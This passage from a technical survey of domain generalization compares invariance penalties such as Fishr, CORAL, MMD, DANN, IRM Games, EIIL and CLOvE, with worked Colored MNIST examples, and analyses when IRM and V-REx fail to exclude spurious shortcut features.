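plus smaller terms. The first part is the ERM step, and the second increases the inner product. The price is that α now sets the strength of the alignment, in place of a separate λ. The steps must also run one after another, and Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, put the training time at m times that of ERM.

Reports differ on whether Fish aligns gradients in deep networks. Shi and colleagues measured a normalised inner product that rose under Fish and fell under ERM. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that the angles between the Fish update and the separate domains' gradients fluctuated considerably on Colored MNIST and on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings and drawings. It also reports that the domains' gradients were less correlated under Fish than under ERM. The expansion above holds only for small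 α, so practical step sizes might explain part of the disagreement.

AND-mask applies a cruder rule. According to *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023), it sets to zero any entry of a domain's gradient whose sign most other domains do not share. Ramé and colleagues object that this rule ignores the size of the gradients and can leave the network stuck where few entries remain nonzero.

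Their own method, Fishr, compares how much the gradients of individual examples vary within each domain. Let vₑ be the variance of these per-example gradients in domain e, computed separately for every weight, and let v̄ be the average of the vectors vₑ. The penalty is

λ × (1/m) Σₑ ‖vₑ − v̄‖².

For the constant term in the last layer, the gradient on one example is p − y, the predicted probability minus the label, so the corresponding entry of vₑ is the variance of p − y. On Colored MNIST, this variance is 0.1625 in domain A and 0.0925 in B under the colour classifier, and 0.1875 in both domains under the shape classifier. These variances equal the mean squared errors, so this part of Fishr resembles V-REx with squared error as the loss.

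Ordinary software returns only the average gradient of a batch, so Fishr uses a package that also returns the gradient for each example. Storing these gradients for a whole large network takes too much memory. Ramé and colleagues therefore compute them only for the final classifier in their larger experiments, smooth the variances with a moving average over batches, and switch the penalty on after a warm-up. This added 2.7% to training time and 0.2% to memory use on PACS, and 6.5% and 7.0% on DomainNet, which has 345 classes.

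The argument for matching gradient variances across domains is that this approximately matches the curvature of the loss. If changing a weight hardly affects the loss in domain A but sharply raises it in domain B, a solution that appears stable in A is fragile in B, and the loss depends on the weights differently in the two domains. Computing curvature directly takes a lot of computation, but the variance of the gradients approximates it near the end of training. On Colored MNIST, the two had almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Ramé and colleagues concede that the approximation is fully justified in theory only under strong assumptions.

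With settings tuned for IRM, Fishr reached 71.2% on the Colored MNIST test domain, against 67.2% for V-REx and 65.6% for IRM. Restricting Fishr to the classifier gave 69.5%, and restricting it to the featuriser gave 73.8%. The 73.8% probably does not reflect greater invariance. A network that ignored colour would score about the same in training, on the test domain and on grey test digits, but this one scored only 65.6% in training and 70.0% on grey digits. It seems to have learned to use colour slightly in the opposite direction to the training correlation, which helps when the test domain reverses that correlation.

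### Feature distributions

Feature alignment requires the distribution of the featuriser's output to be similar across domains, before any classifier acts on it. The methods come from domain adaptation, where data from the new domain is available. Without that data, the same penalties can be applied between pairs of training domains.

CORAL (correlation alignment) compares covariances. If the featuriser outputs d numbers and Cₑ is the d × d covariance matrix of these numbers in domain e, the penalty for two domains is

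‖C_A − C_B‖² / (4d²),

where the norm sums the squares of all entries. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, made this a differentiable loss on the layers of a network, so that training could shape the features to reduce it. Versions for several training domains often add the squared difference between the feature means. The program estimates both from each batch, and the work grows with the square of d. *Deep CORAL* aimed at a method that was easy to add to any network, and the simplicity has a cost. A feature that is always +1 or −1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as a standard normal feature, so CORAL cannot tell them apart. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges this limit, and adds that one can combine CORAL with other alignment losses.

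Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such differences. It relies on a kernel k(z, z′), a function that measures how similar two feature vectors are. A common choice is exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2σ²), where σ sets the distance at which two vectors stop counting as similar. The squared discrepancy between domains A and B is

E[k(z_A, z_A′)] + E[k(z_B, z_B′)] − 2E[k(z_A, z_B)],

the average similarity within each domain minus the average similarity between them. For a suitable kernel, called characteristic, this is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In a batch, the program averages k over all pairs of examples, so the cost grows with the square of the batch size. A poor σ can make the penalty insensitive in practice, since a very large one makes all vectors look alike. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2015) therefore combines several kernels, and applies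 the penalty only to the last layers of a network, whose features are the most specific to the original task.

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) replace the formula with a second network. A domain classifier D receives the features and tries to predict which domain each example came from, while the featuriser learns to make it fail. The featuriser Φ and label classifier w minimise

Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) − λ × (loss of D on the features),

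while D minimises its own loss. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, found a way to train all of this with ordinary gradient descent. They insert a gradient reversal layer between Φ and D. It passes the features on unchanged, but on the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ, so the same step that improves D changes Φ in the direction that makes D worse. If the domains are equally large and D can do no better than guess, the features no longer reveal the domain to it. The extra cost is one more classifier, and a training process that must settle at a saddle point, a balance between two opposed objectives, instead of a minimum.

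CORAL, MMD and DANN do not use the label in their penalties, so they can fail to penalise a shortcut feature. In Colored MNIST, for example, half the images are red in both training domains. A featuriser that outputs only colour therefore has exactly the same feature distribution in each, and all three penalties are zero.

A second problem arises when the proportion of labels differs between domains. If 10% of patients at one hospital have pneumonia and 40% at another, a classifier using perfectly aligned features must diagnose pneumonia at the same rate in both. Whatever that rate is, the error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 30%.

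Class-conditional versions align the features separately within each class. One can compute a CORAL or MMD penalty on the images with label 0 and another on those with label 1, or give DANN a domain classifier for each class. In Colored MNIST, this penalises colour but not shape. These versions need only the class and domain labels that training already uses, but each comparison uses fewer examples per batch.

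They still assume fixed label proportions, as *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representation* (2018) states of its own method. If an X-ray sign appears in 75% of patients with pneumonia and 25% of those without it in every domain, the feature is perfectly aligned within each class. But a patient with the sign has a 75% chance of pneumonia in a domain where half the patients have the disease, and a 25% chance where 10% do. *Domain Invariant Representation Learning with Domain Density Transformations* (2021) accordingly argues for aligning both the distribution of the features and the distribution of the label given the features.

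### The optimal classifier, reached as an equilibrium

IRM Games keeps the original IRM constraint, that one classifier be optimal in every training domain, and changes how training looks for it. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, give each domain e its own classifier wᵉ on top of the shared features. Predictions always come from the average of all of them,

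w_av = (1/m) Σₑ wᵉ,

and each domain may adjust only its own classifier to lower its own risk. The ensemble is acceptable if it is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no domain can lower its risk by changing its classifier while the others stay fixed.

Ahuja and colleagues prove that the ensembles at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors that IRM defines. The proof needs the family of classifiers to be closed under addition and scalar multiplication, which holds for linear classifiers and for ReLU networks of arbitrary depth. Under that assumption, changing one domain's classifier while the others stay fixed can turn the average into any classifier in the family. If the average is not optimal for some domain, changing that domain's classifier can therefore improve the average for that domain, so the ensemble is not at equilibrium. The result removes IRMv1's restriction to linear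 classifiers.

Training updates the domains' classifiers in turn, each by a gradient step on its own domain's risk. One version also trains the featuriser. Another uses the inputs unchanged and trains a full network for each domain, which the theory allows under some further conditions. The drawback is that every domain needs its own classifier or network. Ahuja and colleagues report accuracy similar to or better than IRM's, with much less variation between runs.

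The theorem describes equilibria but does not guarantee that alternating best responses will reach one. If the features contain only the colour of Colored MNIST, the best average logit is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for domain A and ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for domain B. Setting each classifier in turn to its best response lowers A's by 1.62 every round and raises B's by the same amount, without limit. Capping the size of the classifiers stops this but breaks the closure assumption. B's classifier then stays at the cap, A's offsets it, and the ensemble settles at the best average logit for A, which is an equilibrium but not an invariant predictor.

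### When nobody has labelled the domains

All the penalties above, as well as IRM Games, need a domain label for every training example. GroupDRO can use domain labels in place of group labels. For one object-detection task in the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020), the groups were the sessions in which the images were taken.

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) guesses the domains from pooled data. Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proceed as follows:

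1. Train a reference model on all the data with ERM, then freeze it.
2. Give each example a probability of belonging to the first of two domains, and adjust these probabilities by gradient ascent to make the reference model's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
3. Treat the result as domain labels, and train a new model with IRM or another method that needs them.

Suppose the reference model for Colored MNIST is the colour classifier. Greater confidence would lower the loss on images whose colour matches their label and raise it on the others. The penalty is therefore largest when one domain contains all the matching images and the other contains the rest. Colour then agrees with the label 100% of the time in one domain and 0% in the other, compared with 80% and 90% in the original domains. Shape is still right 75% of the time in both.

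This explains how inferred domains can work better than given ones. In *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), IRM with inferred domains reached 68.4% (standard deviation 2.7) on the Colored MNIST test domain. This beat IRM with the original domain labels, but was only 1.5 points above the original IRM result. The same paper used inferred domains with GroupDRO on Waterbirds. Most of the birds on the unexpected background were placed in one domain, and worst-group accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 60.0% for ERM and 84.6% for Sagawa and colleagues, who used annotated groups and a strong weight penalty. A reference model that had not finished training worked better here, probably because a fully trained one has memorised the exceptions and no longer gets them wrong. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) used the procedure to train invariance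 methods when only one domain was available.

The method assumes that the reference model relies on the shortcut. If it relied on shape instead, step 2 would separate the images by whether shape matched the label. Colour would then agree with the label 85% of the time in both inferred domains, and IRM would discard shape and keep colour. Creager and colleagues varied the reference model and found that the inferred domains helped only when the model had captured the shortcut. A user without group labels or some knowledge of the shortcut cannot directly check whether it has.

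| Method | Quantity made equal across domains | Labels needed besides the class | Extra cost over ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx, MM-REx | Risk | Domain | Negligible |
| GroupDRO | None; it lowers the highest risk | Group (label and shortcut), or domain | Under 5% in run time |
| IGA | Average gradient | Domain | Second derivatives through the network |
| Fish | Direction of the average gradient | Domain | One step per domain, in sequence, for each update |
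| Fishr | Variance of per-example gradients | Domain | About 3–7% in time, if limited to the classifier |
| CORAL | Feature covariances, often also means | Domain | A d × d matrix per domain |
| MMD | Feature distribution, through a kernel | Domain | A kernel value for every pair in the batch |
| DANN | Feature distribution, through a domain classifier | Domain | A second classifier and adversarial training |
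| Class-conditional CORAL, MMD or DANN | Feature distribution within each class | Domain | As above, for each class |
| IRM Games | Optimal classifier | Domain | One classifier or network per domain |
| EIIL | Set by the method that uses the inferred domains | None | A reference model and the search for domains |

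## How are the penalties related, and when do they disagree?

Two penalties can rank the same pair of predictors in opposite orders, and the two-bit problem is a simple example that shows why. With the flip rates of Colored MNIST, shape (X₁) differs from the label Y 25% of the time in both training domains, while colour (X₂) differs from it 20% of the time in domain A and 10% in domain B. The loss here is squared error without the factor of ½, so the risks are twice those that Kamath and colleagues report.

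The risk of a predictor aX₁ + bX₂ is

R = 1 − a + a² + b² − cb(2 − a),

where c is the average of X₂ × Y, which is 0.6 in A and 0.8 in B. On the pooled data, the best predictor that uses only shape is 0.5·X₁, and the best that uses only colour is 0.7·X₂.

| Quantity | Colour, 0.7·X₂ | Shape, 0.5·X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in A and in B | 0.65 and 0.37 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| Summed risk (ERM) | 1.02 | 1.50 |
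| Highest risk (GroupDRO over domains) | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Variance of the risks (V-REx) | 0.0196 | 0 |
| Slope in A and in B (IRMv1) | +0.14 and −0.14 | 0 and 0 |
| Squared distance between the domains' gradients (IGA) | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Difference in the feature's mean, all examples (overall alignment) | 0 | 0 |
| Difference in the feature's mean within each class (class-conditional alignment) | 0.2 | 0 |

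GroupDRO agrees with ERM. It can lower the colour predictor's worst risk to 0.64 by reducing the coefficient to 0.6, the best value for domain A. With both inputs, its solution is about 0.35·X₁ + 0.49·X₂, which has a worst risk of 0.53.

V-REx ranks shape above 0.7·X₂ once λ exceeds about 24. But training can also reduce the variance by shrinking the coefficient on colour, so shape beats every colour-only predictor only when λ exceeds 48 (or 24 if one averages the risks instead of summing them). The corresponding threshold for IRMv1 is about 12.5, so the same λ represents a different strength in each method. With both inputs available, V-REx moves gradually from colour to shape. At λ ≈ 31 its predictor starts to follow shape when the two disagree, and at λ = 1,000 it still has a weight of 0.04 on colour.

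Overall feature alignment penalises neither shape nor colour on its own, but it can favour colour. The correlation between the two is 0.3 in A and 0.4 in B, so CORAL penalises a featuriser that outputs both. A strong CORAL penalty pushes the featuriser to drop one input, and the ordinary loss then favours keeping colour. Alignment within classes avoids this because it penalises colour but not shape. Among examples with label +1, the average colour is 0.6 in A and 0.8 in B, while the average shape is 0.5 in both.

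### From the worst domain to equal risks

GroupDRO and V-REx give opposite answers here, yet they are closely related through MM-REx, the minimax form of risk extrapolation. An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* shows that, with two domains, MM-REx is the average risk plus a penalty on the absolute difference between the risks. In the notation used so far, its objective is

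R̄ + (½ − q_min) × |R_A − R_B|,

where q_min is the lowest weight that a domain may receive. GroupDRO is the case q_min = 0. It therefore already penalises unequal risks, but with a fixed weight of one half, which is too small to remove colour in this example. Lowering q_min raises the weight. V-REx, apart from an overall factor, replaces the absolute difference with its square.

At q_min = −0.5, the most extreme mixture gives A a weight of 1.5 and B a weight of −0.5. This corresponds to a domain where colour is wrong 25% of the time, as often as shape. Below q_min = −0.5, MM-REx ranks shape above any colour-only predictor, and at q_min = −3 it drops colour altogether. V-REx's squared penalty never fully removes colour at a finite λ, because it flattens as the risks approach each other. This flatness also makes the gradient change smoothly near equality instead of jumping, which may explain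 why V-REx trained more stably than MM-REx.

### One direction of the gradient

IRMv1 and IGA both use gradients, but IRMv1 uses much less of each one. For the colour predictor, the gradient with respect to the weights (a, b) is (−0.58, +0.20) in A and (−0.44, −0.20) in B. IRMv1 uses only the part along the predictor's own weights, (0, 0.7), which gives the slopes of +0.14 and −0.14. This leaves out the first entries, which measure how much adding shape would help.

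For the shape predictor, the gradients are (0, −0.9) in A and (0, −1.2) in B. Both are orthogonal to its weights, (0.5, 0), so its IRMv1 penalty is zero. The gradients differ, so adding colour would lower the risk faster in B than in A, and the IGA penalty is positive even though this is the best invariant predictor. In this linear model, the gradients are equal only at 2·X₁, which also ignores colour but has four times the best scale and a risk of 3.

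V-REx does not have this difficulty with scale, but it does not determine the scale either. Every multiple of X₁, even −X₁, has the same risk in both domains, so V-REx relies on the ordinary loss to select 0.5·X₁. IRMv1 allows only 0.5·X₁ and the constant zero. Chen and colleagues use the two penalties together because they impose different restrictions.

### IRM as equal calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, 90% of the patients to whom it gives a 90% chance of illness should be ill. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) connects calibration to IRM. If 85% of the patients given a 90% chance are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the features behind the prediction are related to illness differently at the two hospitals, and the classifier may be using a shortcut.

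A classifier f is calibrated in every domain if E[Y | f(X) = v] = v for each output v in each domain. Invariance requires only that this expectation be the same in all domains, whether or not it equals v. For the squared and cross-entropy losses, invariance is equivalent to the original IRM constraint applied to the classifier's output. Wald and colleagues prove that relabelling the outputs of any invariant binary classifier can make it calibrated in every training domain without raising its squared error in any of them.

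The colour predictor fails this test, since it is too confident in A and not confident enough in B. The test also exposes the gap between IRM and IRMv1. Under the squared loss, the IRMv1 slope equals

2 × E[f(X) × (f(X) − Y)],

which is an average of the calibration errors at all output values, each multiplied by the output itself. Errors at different outputs can therefore cancel. With the flip rates above, no predictor that uses colour achieves this in both domains at once, but at some other flip rates one does. Kamath and colleagues prove that adding more domains would not help in those cases, because two different domains already determine which predictors have zero slope everywhere.

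Wald and colleagues designed a penalty, CLOvE, that prevents this cancellation. It computes a calibration error for each example by subtracting the classifier's confidence from 1 if the answer is right, or from 0 if it is wrong. It then multiplies the errors of every pair of examples in a domain, giving more weight to pairs with similar confidence. The penalty is zero only if the classifier is calibrated in every domain. In the two-bit problem, only the shape predictor and the constant predictor meet this condition. Wald and colleagues also prove that, for a family of Gaussian problems, a linear classifier ignores the shortcut features if it is calibrated in more than twice as many domains as there are shortcut features.

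The experiments support using calibration as a diagnostic. Wald and colleagues trained 100 models each with ERM, IRM and CLOvE on Colored MNIST and measured the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The average ECE on held-out data from the training domains had a correlation of −0.92 with test-domain accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty.

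Fine-tuning the top layers of existing models with CLOvE also improved accuracy on datasets from WILDS. On satellite images, accuracy in the worst unseen region rose from 32.6% to 44.2% for a model first trained with ERM. On tissue slides from an unseen hospital, it rose from 66.7% to 75.8%, although the ERM runs there had a standard deviation of 14 points. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from agreement between domains. On online comments labelled for toxicity, CLOvE raised the ERM model's accuracy from 63.7% to 80.4%, but calibrating on pooled data, which does not compare domains, was enough to reach 77.0%. On the satellite images, pooled calibration added only half a point.

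In *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, Yoshida and Naganuma (2024) use calibration to check whether practical versions of IRM achieve IRM's goal of invariance. They point out that a model can be invariant but miscalibrated, for example if it is ten points overconfident in every domain, so they measure how much the expected calibration error (ECE) varies between domains, including the test domain.

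On Colored MNIST, calibration differed less between the training and test domains with IRMv1 than with ERM, and a larger λ improved calibration in the test domain. This did not hold on three other datasets, one of rotated digits and two of photographs and drawings. Yoshida and Naganuma stopped training at a point where the methods had similar OOD accuracy, then averaged the variance of ECE over the three datasets. The average was 31.1 for IRMv1 and 13.4 for ERM, so IRMv1 was less invariant by this measure. They conclude that IB-IRM, which adds a feature-variance penalty to IRMv1, was the most consistent, but its average was 9.4 and that of IRM Games was 9.2.

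Equal ECE is also a weaker condition than equal calibration, because ECE discards the sign of the error. The colour predictor is five points overconfident in A and five points underconfident in B, so its ECE is the same in both. The problem would show up only in the test domain, where the predictor is right 10% of the time. Yoshida and Naganuma justify the measure by assuming that modern networks are overconfident everywhere, but this predictor is underconfident in B.

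### Equal risk when some inputs are harder

In the worked example, V-REx and IRMv1 agree on shape because shape is equally reliable for every image. They can disagree if the domains contain different proportions of harder inputs. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) studies this case.

Suppose that the label disagrees with shape for 10% of clearly written digits and 40% of unclear ones, in every domain. The best shape-based predictor has a risk of 0.36 on the clear digits and 0.96 on the unclear ones. If 80% of the digits in domain A are clear but only 20% in domain B, its overall risks are 0.48 and 0.84. Their variance is 0.032, higher than the colour predictor's 0.0196. V-REx therefore penalises the invariant shape predictor more than the colour shortcut, and increasing λ widens the gap.

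Wong and colleagues correct for this by comparing the domains on a common mixture of inputs. For each pair of domains, they weight every loss in one domain by the density of the example's invariant features in the other:

R^{AB}(f) = E_A[p_B(X_inv) × loss],

with R^{BA} defined the other way round, and penalise the squared difference between the two. In the example, clear digits receive a total weight of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in both domains and unclear digits also receive 0.16, so the weighted risk of the shape predictor is 0.21 in each. The colour predictor's weighted risks are still unequal, at 0.21 in A and 0.12 in B.

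Computing the weights requires the density of the invariant features, the same features the method is supposed to find. Wong and colleagues handle this by alternating between training the predictor with the current densities and fitting a new density model for each domain to the predictor's features. They give no guarantee that this converges.

It worked on versions of Colored MNIST in which the rate of label noise depends on the digit. The figures are test-domain accuracies in percent.

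| Method | Same mix of digits in each domain | Different mixes |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8 | 51.1 |
| IRM | 67.2 | 61.3 |
| V-REx | 67.4 | 58.2 |
| Weighted risk invariance | 75.1 | 74.7 |

IRM also lost accuracy when the mix changed, though its constraint remains correct in this setting. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data IRM needs, since a violation that affects only a few examples can have little effect on the average slope over a whole domain. Their models had the benefit of oracle selection. Even so, the advantage of weighted risk invariance over ERM almost disappeared on five collections of natural images, where it averaged 62.5% and ERM 62.0%. Either those domains do not differ much in difficulty, or the estimated densities are too inaccurate to correct for the difference.

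### The causal direction decides which condition is right

IRM requires the distribution of the label given the feature to be the same across domains. Class-conditional alignment requires this of the feature given the label, and overall alignment requires it of the feature alone. All three accept shape in the two-bit problem because labels and shapes are balanced in both domains. Changing the proportion of labels or shapes in one domain is enough to make them disagree, and which of them still accept shape depends on whether shape causes the label or the label causes shape.

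Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a direct definition of what a predictor should ignore. Let Z be an attribute that ought not to matter, such as the sentiment of a product review when the task is to predict whether readers will find it helpful. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if its output would be the same had Z been different and everything else unchanged. Nobody observes the same review written in another mood, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that any such predictor must satisfy on ordinary data:

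- If the label causes the input, as a critic's opinion of a film causes the words of the review, predictions must be independent of Z within each class.
- If the input causes the label, as the text of a review causes readers to vote it helpful, and a common cause links Z to the label, predictions must be independent of Z overall.
- If the input causes the label but the link to Z comes from how the sample was selected, predictions must again be independent of Z within each class, provided that Z has no other connection with the label.

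A model generally cannot satisfy both kinds of independence at once. If a binary label is more often positive for upbeat reviews, and predictions within each class have the same distribution for upbeat reviews as for others, then predictions must be more positive for upbeat reviews overall, unless they carry no information about the label. Veitch and colleagues note that the same conflict appears in research on fairness, where Z is a protected attribute such as sex. Fairness researchers call independence overall demographic parity and independence within classes equalised odds.

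Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, extend the argument to data with domain labels but no measurements of Z. They assume that causal relations stay fixed across domains while a hidden common cause of Z and the label varies. Under these assumptions, they prove that only three families of causal structure are possible, and that each keeps a different distribution of the invariant feature fixed.

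The table illustrates them with a binary feature and invented numbers. Each entry gives the percentage in one domain and then in another.

| Percentage | Feature causes label, and the feature's frequency changes | Label causes feature, and the label's frequency changes | Feature causes label, and another cause of the label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with the feature | 50, 80 | 50, 65 | **50, 50** |
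| Positive labels among examples with the feature | **75, 75** | 75, 92 | 75, 90 |
| Examples with the feature among positive labels | 75, 92 | **75, 75** | 75, 69 |
| Condition that accepts the feature | IRM | Class-conditional alignment | Overall alignment |

Smoking and lung cancer fit the first column. The proportion of smokers varies between hospitals, but the effect of smoking does not, so IRM's condition is appropriate and both kinds of alignment would wrongly penalise smoking as a feature. Wang and Veitch's example for the middle column is a system that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. The disease causes the damage visible in the photographs, but lighting and worn cameras also affect the image. If the disease is more common at one clinic, overall alignment produces the errors described in the previous section. IRM's condition is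 also inappropriate here, because the same visible damage is stronger evidence of disease where the disease is common.

The last column corresponds to the review example. If people who buy books are more upbeat than people who buy electronics, they may write more cheerful reviews and also vote "helpful" more readily. Review quality need not differ between the two groups, so overall alignment correctly accepts quality as a feature, but reviews of the same quality get more votes among book buyers. Invariance gives a weaker guarantee in this case. Veitch and colleagues must also assume that the hidden cause adds the same amount to the label whatever the feature's value. Otherwise the relation between quality and votes could differ in every domain, and training data could not determine it for a new one.

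Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, because it applies to whole distributions and a predictor that satisfies it could still change its output on individual examples. Enforcing the wrong condition can leave the shortcut in place or remove useful features along with it. Someone who applies a penalty must therefore know, or guess, how the data arose, and domain labels alone do not provide that information.

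Wang and Veitch identify one approach that works under all three structures. If one can transform each input in every way that changes only Z, and force the predictor to give the same output for all versions, the result is the best counterfactually invariant predictor. The difficulty is then in choosing the transformations, because one has to know which changes do not affect the label. For instance, changing the colours in a photograph of a bird may make it look like a different species.

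## When does the invariance objective fail in theory?

IRM can fail even on data whose causal structure suits it, either because the shortcut cannot be identified from the training domains or because the penalty does not enforce the constraint it replaces.

### Too few training domains

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which the label is +1 or −1 and each input mixes invariant and shortcut features, all Gaussian. For each label, the invariant features have the same average in every domain, while the averages and noise variance of the k shortcut features may change between domains. The model assumes unlimited data, so any failure comes from the objective itself.

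If the mixture and the featuriser are both linear, whether IRM avoids shortcuts depends on the number of training domains, m. When m is greater than k, every useful predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the shortcuts, except for unusual combinations of domains. When m is k or less and the shortcut averages are linearly independent, some predictor satisfies the constraint, uses the shortcuts and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so the predictor that minimises the IRM objective relies on shortcuts.

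A small example with two shortcuts and two domains shows why the invariance objective can fail. If a Gaussian feature has mean a for label +1, mean −a for label −1 and variance v for both, the best classifier multiplies it by 2a/v.

| Feature | Average for label +1 in A | Average for label +1 in B | Variance | Best coefficient in A | Best coefficient in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z₁ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
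| Z₂ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Z₁ + 2Z₂ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The combination Z₁ + 2Z₂ satisfies the constraint, although neither shortcut does alone. With balanced labels, it predicts the label correctly 98.7% of the time in both domains, compared with 84.1% for an invariant feature with average 1 and variance 1. In a domain where the shortcut averages change sign, the combination is correct 1.3% of the time. Each training domain adds one equation that the k weights of such a combination must satisfy. A third domain with averages of 1 and 1 would rule out every combination of these two shortcuts.

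V-REx fails in the same example. Given the label, the combination has the same distribution in A and B, so its risk is equal in both and the penalty is zero at any λ. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this for domains with equal noise variance. For unequal variances, they construct a different combination that uses only shortcuts and has the same error rate in every training domain. If the shortcuts are informative enough, it achieves a lower V-REx objective than the best invariant predictor at any λ.

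In a simulation with three invariant features and six shortcuts, the invariant features alone allowed 71.9% accuracy and the shortcuts 99.8%. With fewer than six domains, IRM performed like ERM and failed when the shortcuts reversed. With exactly six, it occasionally found the invariant solution, and with more than six, it came close to the best invariant predictor. Training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless λ and the learning rate were carefully tuned.

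Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more shortcut dimensions than training domains. Colored MNIST has only one shortcut, so its two domains are enough by this count. However, the number of domains needed also depends on how the domains can vary. Kamath and colleagues give a more general condition under which two domains are enough, for inputs and labels with finitely many possible values. If the probability of every combination is an analytic function of a parameter that varies across domains (a smooth function whose values on any small interval determine the rest), almost any two domains identify the predictors that satisfy the original IRM constraint across the whole family of domains. This does not contradict the Gaussian result, because Gaussian features can take infinitely many values.

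Continuity alone is not enough. In one example, only the reliability of colour changes over the first quarter of the parameter's range, and only the reliability of shape changes after that. Shape would therefore look invariant even with infinitely many training domains from the first quarter.

### Domains far from the training data

With a nonlinear featuriser, having more domains than shortcuts no longer guarantees success. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor as follows:

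1. Around each training domain's shortcut averages, for each label, draw a ball that contains nearly all of that domain's examples.
2. Inside the balls, output only the invariant features.
3. Outside them, output the shortcuts too, and use the same coefficients as ERM.

If the noise variance is 1 and the squared radius of each ball is ε times k, the share of training examples outside the balls is at most

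p = exp(−k × min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

With k = 100 and ε = 2, this is less than four in a million. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks roughly in proportion to p². The variance of the error rates, which V-REx would penalise, shrinks at the same rate because the predictor's errors can differ between domains only on those few examples. But in a domain whose shortcut averages are far from all the training averages, almost every input falls outside the balls and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the shortcuts are strong and their correlation with the label reverses there, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

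This proves that a bad predictor can very nearly satisfy the objective, but not that gradient descent would find it. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the construction needs domains that barely overlap, so that the featuriser can memorise where the training data lie. Colored MNIST has no unseen region of this kind, because every combination of shape and colour occurs in both training domains.

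Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that if the training domains covered the space of possible domains, ERM or distributionally robust optimisation would do as well as IRM. This argument omits the intermediate case of Colored MNIST, where the training domains lack the reversed correlation on which ERM fails, but the original IRM constraint still identifies shape.

### Shortcut predictors that IRMv1 accepts

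Calibration errors at different outputs can cancel in the IRMv1 slope, and Kamath and colleagues show that this can make IRMv1 worse than ERM. An example is the two-bit problem in which shape (X₁) is wrong 10% of the time in both training domains, and colour (X₂) is wrong 11% of the time in A and 40% in B. The loss is again squared error without the factor of ½.

For a predictor f = aX₁ + bX₂, the slope is zero when

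a² + b² + 1.6abc = 0.8a + bc,

where c is the average of X₂ × Y, which is 0.78 in A and 0.2 in B. For this to hold at both values of c, the terms containing c must cancel by themselves. That requires either b = 0, which gives shape alone or the constant zero, or a = 0.625. In the second case the remaining terms give b = ±0.331. These predictors have zero slope for every value of c, so adding domains in which only the reliability of colour differs cannot exclude them.

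| Predictor | Risk in A | Risk in B | Sum | Risk where colour is wrong 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: 0.718·X₁ + 0.208·X₂ | 0.272 | 0.375 | 0.646 | 0.552 |
| Best invariant: 0.8·X₁ | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.720 | 0.360 |
| Zero slope with colour: 0.625·X₁ + 0.331·X₂ | 0.242 | 0.434 | 0.676 | 0.765 |

As λ grows, IRMv1 approaches the zero-slope predictor with the lowest summed risk, shown in the last row. This predictor puts more weight on colour than ERM does and has a higher risk when colour reverses.

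This predictor violates the original constraint. When shape and colour are both +1, its output is 0.956, but the average label is 0.973 in A and 0.862 in B. When shape is +1 and colour is −1, its output is 0.294, but the average label is 0.053 in A and 0.714 in B. In each domain, one output is too high and the other too low, and the errors cancel once weighted by frequency and output. V-REx would also penalise this predictor, because its risks in A and B differ by 0.19.

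This failure changes the predictors' confidence but not their accuracy, because all three follow shape when the two inputs disagree and so are right 90% of the time in every domain. Under squared loss, the extra solutions exist only if shape is wrong less than 14.6% of the time (or more than 85.4%, in which case its opposite is reliable). They do not exist in the original Colored MNIST, where shape is wrong 25% of the time. When shape is wrong 10% of the time, the colour-using solution has a lower IRMv1 objective than the shape-only solution if colour's average error rate in training is below about 29%. Here it is 25.5%. Kamath and colleagues found the same kind of failure with logistic loss when shape was wrong 5% of the time.

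The paper's experiments with neural networks only partly reproduced the prediction. In a version of Colored MNIST with colour error rates of 20% and 25%, IRMv1 no longer outperformed ERM but was not clearly worse. The failure was clearer when the network processed shape and colour in separate branches, a setup closer to the two-bit problem.

The original IRM constraint has a different weakness, because several invariant predictors may satisfy it and IRM may select the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues describe two features that each take the values −1, 0 and +1. For both features, the average label at each value is 0.3 times that value in every domain. The second feature is zero more often in some domains than in others. If it is rarely zero in training, IRM selects it because it gives the lower training risk. In a domain where it is almost always zero, it is almost useless, while the first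 feature works as well as before.

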